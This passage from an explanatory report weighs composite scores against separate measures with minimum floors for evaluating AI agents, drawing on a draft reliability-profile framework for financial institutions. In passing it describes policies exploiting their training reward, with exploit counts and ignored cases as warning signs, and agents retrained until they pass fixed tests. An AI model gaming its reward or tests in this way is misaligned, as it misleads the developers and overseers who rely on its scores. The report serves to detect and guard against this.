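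The designer should also change the weights slightly and add or remove an entrant to see whether the ranking changes. A stays ahead of B under such changes, but doubling the weight on return or drawdown switches the top two places in StockBench. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because changing the weights won't reveal a problem that every component misses.

For the last check, the developer plots each component separately during training, along with at least one measure that isn't part of the reward. If the reward rises while the unused measure stays flat or falls, the policy may be exploiting the score. Counting how often each exception applies also helps, since the growing share of ignored crystals was an early sign of trouble.

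These measurements have to be frequent, because the share of correct answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment fell by almost two thirds in five training steps. The measure left out of the reward may also share the reward's errors, as the exploit counts in the medical study did. If a developer repeatedly uses that measure to choose between training runs, they are selecting for it, and it gradually stops being an independent check.

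### One score or a profile with minimum levels?

An evaluator can report the criteria separately instead of combining them, and require a minimum on the most important ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated in September, proposes this for AI agents at financial institutions.

A profile describes one agent as a particular institution has set it up. It states how independently the agent acts, where it is used, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. Test results such as success across repeated runs, robustness and rule compliance remain separate. The institution sets minimum levels, called floors, before testing. Failing a safety floor blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high, much as the Princeton group kept safety out of its reliability average. For an agent that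 reviews alerts about possible financial crime, one floor is that it must not invent facts in its reports.

The proposal does include one summary figure, which rates the evidence rather than the agent. Each of the four parts of the description is at Level 1 if the institution only states it, Level 2 if the institution has tested it, and Level 3 if an independent assessor has. The summary figure is the lowest of the four levels, so a profile with levels of 3, 3, 1 and 3 is at Level 1, although its average is 2.5. Using the lowest level prevents strong evidence about an agent's permissions from hiding untested controls. The four separate levels stay visible, so readers can distinguish this profile from one with Level 1 throughout.

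Institutions can game a profile too. They have a reason to describe an agent as less independent than it is, for example by claiming that a person reviews every important action when that person approves everything automatically. Hsu and colleagues would check how long approvals take, how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal, and whether they notice harmless but clearly wrong proposals inserted as a test. These checks are unproven because the overall approach still needs trials on real agents.

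Luck also affects whether an agent passes a floor. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of runs has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 runs without a violation. If a good agent has a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent floors, it has a 60 percent chance of passing them all. Adding floors makes it harder for a bad agent to pass, but more good agents fail too unless each test is longer.

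| Choice | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single composite score | Ranks any number of agents and can serve as a training reward | A serious failure can disappear in the total, and someone has to defend the weights |
| Separate measures with floors | A failure on a critical measure can't be offset | No ranking among agents that pass, more testing, and luck near the floors |
| Floors first, then a composite for agents that pass | Ranks agents without letting a critical failure be offset | Requires both floors and weights, and all the testing |

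The extra testing can be expensive. Hsu and colleagues expect Levels 1 and 2 to be cheap enough for an institution to cover many agents, but Level 3 costs more. Comparing agents across institutions is the most expensive because it requires a shared test environment and a hidden set of tasks that changes over time. Profiles also expire. In the draft's examples they last one month, but they expire sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change significantly.

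A composite may be enough for a low-risk choice among many similar agents, but floors are worth their drawbacks when one failure could do serious harm. Training still requires a single number, so a developer may need a composite reward even if they use a profile to decide whether to release the agent. Skalse and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which a learned reward helps produce a policy in a controlled setting and separate tests validate the policy before deployment. If the developer keeps retraining the agent until it passes the same tests, those tests also become targets, and the developer needs new ones.
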